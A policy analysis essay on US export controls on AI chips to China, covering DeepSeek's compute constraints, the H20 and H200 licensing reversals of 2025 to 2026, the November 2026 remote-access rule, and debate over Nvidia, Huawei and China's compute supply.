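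Their other main point was that controls affect deployment more than any single training run. They estimated that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on deployment. If a company that uses 30 chips for training and 70 for deployment lost half its chips, it could still train the same model, but it would have only 20 chips left for deployment, a cut of 71%. A comparison of finished models would show no damage at first. The damage would appear in later models, because companies also use deployed models to produce training data for the next ones.

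The weakness of this argument in January 2025 was that China could still legally buy the H20, which performed well in deployment, where Heim and Huang thought the controls should hurt most. They noted this and said the US should address it. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without restriction. So their argument described how well-designed controls could limit deployment more than how the existing ones did.

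There is little direct evidence from the time that the controls were constraining DeepSeek. After R1's release, DeepSeek had widespread outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely. Even if CSIS was right, this does not show that the controls caused the shortage, since a sudden rush of users can overwhelm any company. OpenAI, which was free to buy any chip, had to limit the use of its GPT-4.5 model that winter because it was short of chips.

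### What Liang said about chips

The most widely quoted evidence that the controls were binding comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2024, half a year before R1, the journalist Lily Yu asked him whether he planned to raise money. He said he had no such plans in the short term, because money had never been DeepSeek's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was speaking to a Chinese outlet, before DeepSeek was famous, and had little reason to flatter American policy. But he also told Yu that anyone on his team could use the training cluster at any time without approval. DeepSeek seems to have had enough chips for everyday experiments but not for the larger models it wanted to build.

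Another remark from the interview has led supporters of the controls astray. Liang estimated that even China's best work needed twice as much compute as the world's best to get the same result, because of weaker model designs and training methods. It might need twice as much again because it got less out of its data:

2 × 2 = 4 times the compute for the same result.

Heim and Huang cite this as an admitted fourfold "compute disadvantage". CSIS puts it at two to four times and attributes it to using the H800 instead of the H100. When Liang made the estimate, he didn't mention a chip shortage or the H800. He was describing a gap in know-how, which he said DeepSeek was trying to close and which would have existed even if Chinese companies could have bought every chip they wanted. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the effect of the controls, although such a gap does make a shortage worse,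 because a company that needs four times the compute and has a third of the chips is effectively twelve times behind.

Defenders of the controls also disagree about how short of chips DeepSeek was. Amodei wrote that it was not substantially more constrained than American AI companies. Heim and Huang called the compute gap its "primary constraint", and Liang's complaint about the bans supports them. If Amodei is right, R1's success is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the controls, but it also means the controls were not yet constraining DeepSeek. If Heim and Huang are right, DeepSeek matched o1 despite being constrained by the controls, which makes R1 a more serious test of them than their defenders admit.

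Heim and Huang have the better evidence. The estimated chip stock was about half as useful for training as its headline number suggests, and DeepSeek's engineers later blamed export controls for the small size of their cluster. Both sides can still be partly right, because DeepSeek had enough chips to train V3, which needed only 2,048, but too few for a much larger run. Amodei also expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters.

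### Can "too early to tell" excuse anything?

The H800 loophole was part of the policy, which weakens the defence that the controls needed more time or would have worked without loopholes. Defenders could say the same of any policy. Former officials told CSIS that it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that sales of the H800 and the older A800 were defeating the purpose of the rule, but the government did not act until October 2023. Allen concluded that R1 partly reflected the failure of the 2022 rule and its slow correction, although he still thought that controls could work. That is more candid than saying R1 was no evidence of failure at all. The government will probably be slow to fix its rules again, so any judgement of what the controls can achieve should account for delays and gaps.

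The argument from delay came with rough dates. Two to three years from October 2023 runs to October 2026, and Amodei named 2026–2027. By then a shortage should have been plain, and it was. Liang told investors on 20 May 2026 that China was six to 18 months behind the US in AI, mainly because it lacked compute, not talent, as Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. The talk became public in July, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. In 2024 Liang had put much of the gap down to methods and data, so the change is what one would expect if the controls had taken effect slowly. A founder may want to tell investors about a problem that money can help solve, but DeepSeek's conduct supports his account. In November 2026 it cut off long conversations and set daily limits for users who did not pay, to save scarce computing power,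 according to Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*.

Evidence of a widening gap between American and Chinese models is harder to find. Ball thought the gap could widen as newer chips spread, and Patel and colleagues expected Chinese companies to take longer to match each American advance. R1 came about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Liang's range of six to 18 months would mean this delay had grown, while the three to six months that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October 2026 would mean it had barely changed.

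## The fight over H20 and H200 sales, 2025–2026

After R1, the argument over export controls soon narrowed to the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China. Reasoning models produce such long answers that they need far more compute for deployment than ordinary chatbots do. Heim and Sihao Huang thought controls should hurt deployment most, and the H20 was well suited to it.

On 29 January 2025, the leaders of the House China committee, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, asking him to consider controls on the H20 and a crackdown on chips designed for running models (House China Select Committee, 2025). Amodei also called for a ban on the H20 in his essay, published the same day. Citing Liang's complaint about the chip embargo, the two lawmakers rejected the view that R1 had shown the controls to be ineffective,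 but they took the H800 as proof that the government updated its rules too slowly. They also wrote that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of the H20. DeepSeek reported training R1 on H800s, so the H20 mattered more for running R1 and its successors than for training R1.

### Washington's reversals and Beijing's refusals

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20s to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The H20 still met the 2023 limits, so officials wrote a new requirement for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, the two properties that made it good at deployment. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20s (Nvidia,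 2025).

A group quoted by Fidelity also alleged that DeepSeek's V3 cluster had probably broken an older US rule on using chips in large supercomputers. If true, this would complicate the defence that DeepSeek trained R1 on lawful chips, but Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

The licence requirement kept the H20 out of China for only three months. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the news on Chinese state television (Fortune, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, an unusual arrangement for a policy based on national security.

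Beijing then discouraged the purchases that Washington had just allowed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in late October, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter of the April ban.

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a larger reversal than the one in July. The H200 is better than the H800, the chip used to train V3 and R1, which the United States had banned from export to China two years earlier. It does arithmetic as fast as the H800 and has full-speed links and far more memory.

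The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into force on 15 January 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials would judge applications case by case, where they had previously presumed denial, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualified, with a score of about 15,800. The rule also set conditions:

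- Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the US.

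Few chips reached China at first. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China began issuing its own import licences in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

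AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of early November, cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That many H200s have nearly five times the arithmetic speed of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, but they are only a tenth of what Washington would have let each company buy.

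The 600,000 figure may be too high. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips, and Kessler had said in mid-July that hardly any had arrived. Either the stockpile was smaller than 600,000, or Nvidia may not count a sale until the customer takes delivery. In both cases, Beijing was holding back far more H200s than it had let in.

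The bureau tightened the rules again on 16 November, filing a rule on remote access that would take effect three days later. The next day, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The US approval was still in place, so the new rule cannot by itself explain the decision.

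### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security had long required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips from someone else. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that gap. A data centre in any country now needs a licence to obtain advanced chips if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

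The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, counted across all data centres that operate as one system:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The cluster that trained V3 would score about 32 million, so a Chinese company could not now rent one like it abroad without a licence. It could still train V3 below the threshold, but a run that took 57 days on 2,048 chips would take about five months on 760. The limit therefore matters much more to a company that wants to build a larger model or serve many users.

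Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to keep serving them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. It also requires a licence, unless the buyer is American, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for strict licensing in Singapore 22 months earlier.

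### Jensen Huang's case and his opponents'

Jensen Huang had lobbied for months for the H200 approval. In May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said they had helped cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from about 95% to 50% in four years. By that autumn, he was saying the share had fallen to zero. He argued that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and that Huawei spends the money on better chips. Those companies' engineers also start writing programs for Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. The United States, he argued, would then lose the Chinese market and its influence over how the rest of the world builds AI.

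Nvidia lost a great deal, but "zero" exaggerates the loss. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, estimates that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market over the whole of 2025 (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special approval, at a total list price of over $35 billion. AsiaOne does not say how many had arrived, but Nvidia clearly still had Chinese customers.

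Huang's opponents begin with what China could do with the chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of the flow of advanced chips to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes both statements. Neither statement rebuts the economic argument, since a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the country.

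Huang (2026) hardly made that argument in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, which never mentions Huawei or Nvidia's lost sales. He said that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, which is the mildest form of the old argument. But he added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That principle accepts that Washington should limit what China gets and leaves open only how much.

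Most of the hearing concerned diversion, the resale or transfer of chips to buyers who are not legally allowed to have them. Lawmakers asked about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips and may have passed some on to China. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He had once said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). He now told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. That weakens his case for licensed sales, because conditions on who may use a chip do little if the seller cannot tell where its chips go.

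### Can Huawei take Nvidia's place?

DeepSeek is a good test of the Huawei argument because it is short of chips and has some of China's best engineers. It has moved towards Huawei, as Jensen Huang predicted. On 30 September 2026, it released versions of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as a trade in which Huawei needs a leading AI developer to make its chips useful and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

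So far, Ascend chips have mainly run DeepSeek's finished models. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper, says DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on them. In remarks to investors reported in September 2026, Liang called training on more domestic chips a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering chips for this training as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

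Neither report shows that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model. The closest evidence is from June, when a team that included Huawei further trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) bases this account on a post by the Shenzhen government. The team updated all of the model's parameters, which is harder than running the model. But this was post-training, which follows pre-training and took only a small fraction of V3's chip-hours. Chips that can handle post-training for a few days may still fail too often, or communicate too slowly, in a two-month run on many thousands of chips.

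Limited supply is a bigger problem for Jensen Huang's argument. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet their target specification, so Huawei sorts them into several grades and pairs weak memory with weak processors. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, an H200 sold to a Chinese company adds to China's total chip supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

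A B300 does 16-bit arithmetic up to about 2.5 times as fast as an H200. The upper estimate of Huawei's 2026 output in Feith's testimony, 160,000 B300 equivalents, would therefore match about 400,000 H200s. If the report of a stockpile in Hong Kong is accurate, the stockpile contains half as much computing power again.

Huang has a better case over a longer period. A waiting list of more than a year gives Huawei and SMIC the money and a reason to build factories, and DeepSeek's software will still be available when the chips arrive. How quickly supply can grow depends on the separate American controls on chipmaking machines. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang, who named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as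 a remaining bottleneck. SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure covers chips of every kind and shows little about AI chips. If China solves the lithography problem, the controls on Nvidia will have given Huawei a large protected market, but until then they mostly leave Chinese companies with fewer chips.

Beijing's behaviour also undermines Huang's remedy. In the summer, Chinese officials told companies that they could import limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. Officials evidently agree with Huang that Nvidia's sales would come partly at Huawei's expense, at least for running models, which Huawei's chips can already do. That gives them a reason to restrict imports, so Washington cannot win back Nvidia's old market simply by allowing sales.

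### How short of chips was China?

Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented compute would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that the institute thought rented compute could then make up about a third of China's total.

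Together these figures give a rough idea of what the rule could cost China:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027, as projected before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad (million H100 equivalents) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Share of total | 30% | about 33% |
| Implied total (million) | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Implied total without renting (million) | 2.3 | 5.6 |

If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, their total would still grow from 3.3 million to 5.6 million over the year, a rise of about 70% instead of the projected 150% or so. These figures combine two organisations' estimates, and the domestic estimate may assume H200 deliveries that Nvidia has since stopped. The rule will also not end all renting, because companies can apply for licences and can use small clusters without one. It will probably slow China's growth in compute considerably but not reverse it.

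Tencent and Alibaba both described damage from the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the next versions of Tencent's models. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Both men were giving bad news to their own shareholders, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating the shortage to lobby against the rule. Lau also expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run, which is close to what Jensen Huang had warned would happen. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia.

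American rules caused these setbacks. They also bar Chinese companies from legally buying Blackwells, which is why a server with eight or so of them cost more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, on China's grey market in October. The H200 shortage, by contrast, arose because demand for AI had grown and Beijing had kept out most of the legal supply. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, even though Washington had legalised sales in the meantime. Letting in all 600,000 chips would have increased China's total compute by nearly a fifth.

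Beijing chose to impose its limits, but American policy gave it a reason to do so. Washington had banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and a Chinese company that built its data centres around Nvidia's chips would have had to trust that Washington's next decision would also allow sales. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026, companies that had intended to run their models on H200s had to change their plans, as one of the analysts in Tao pointed out.
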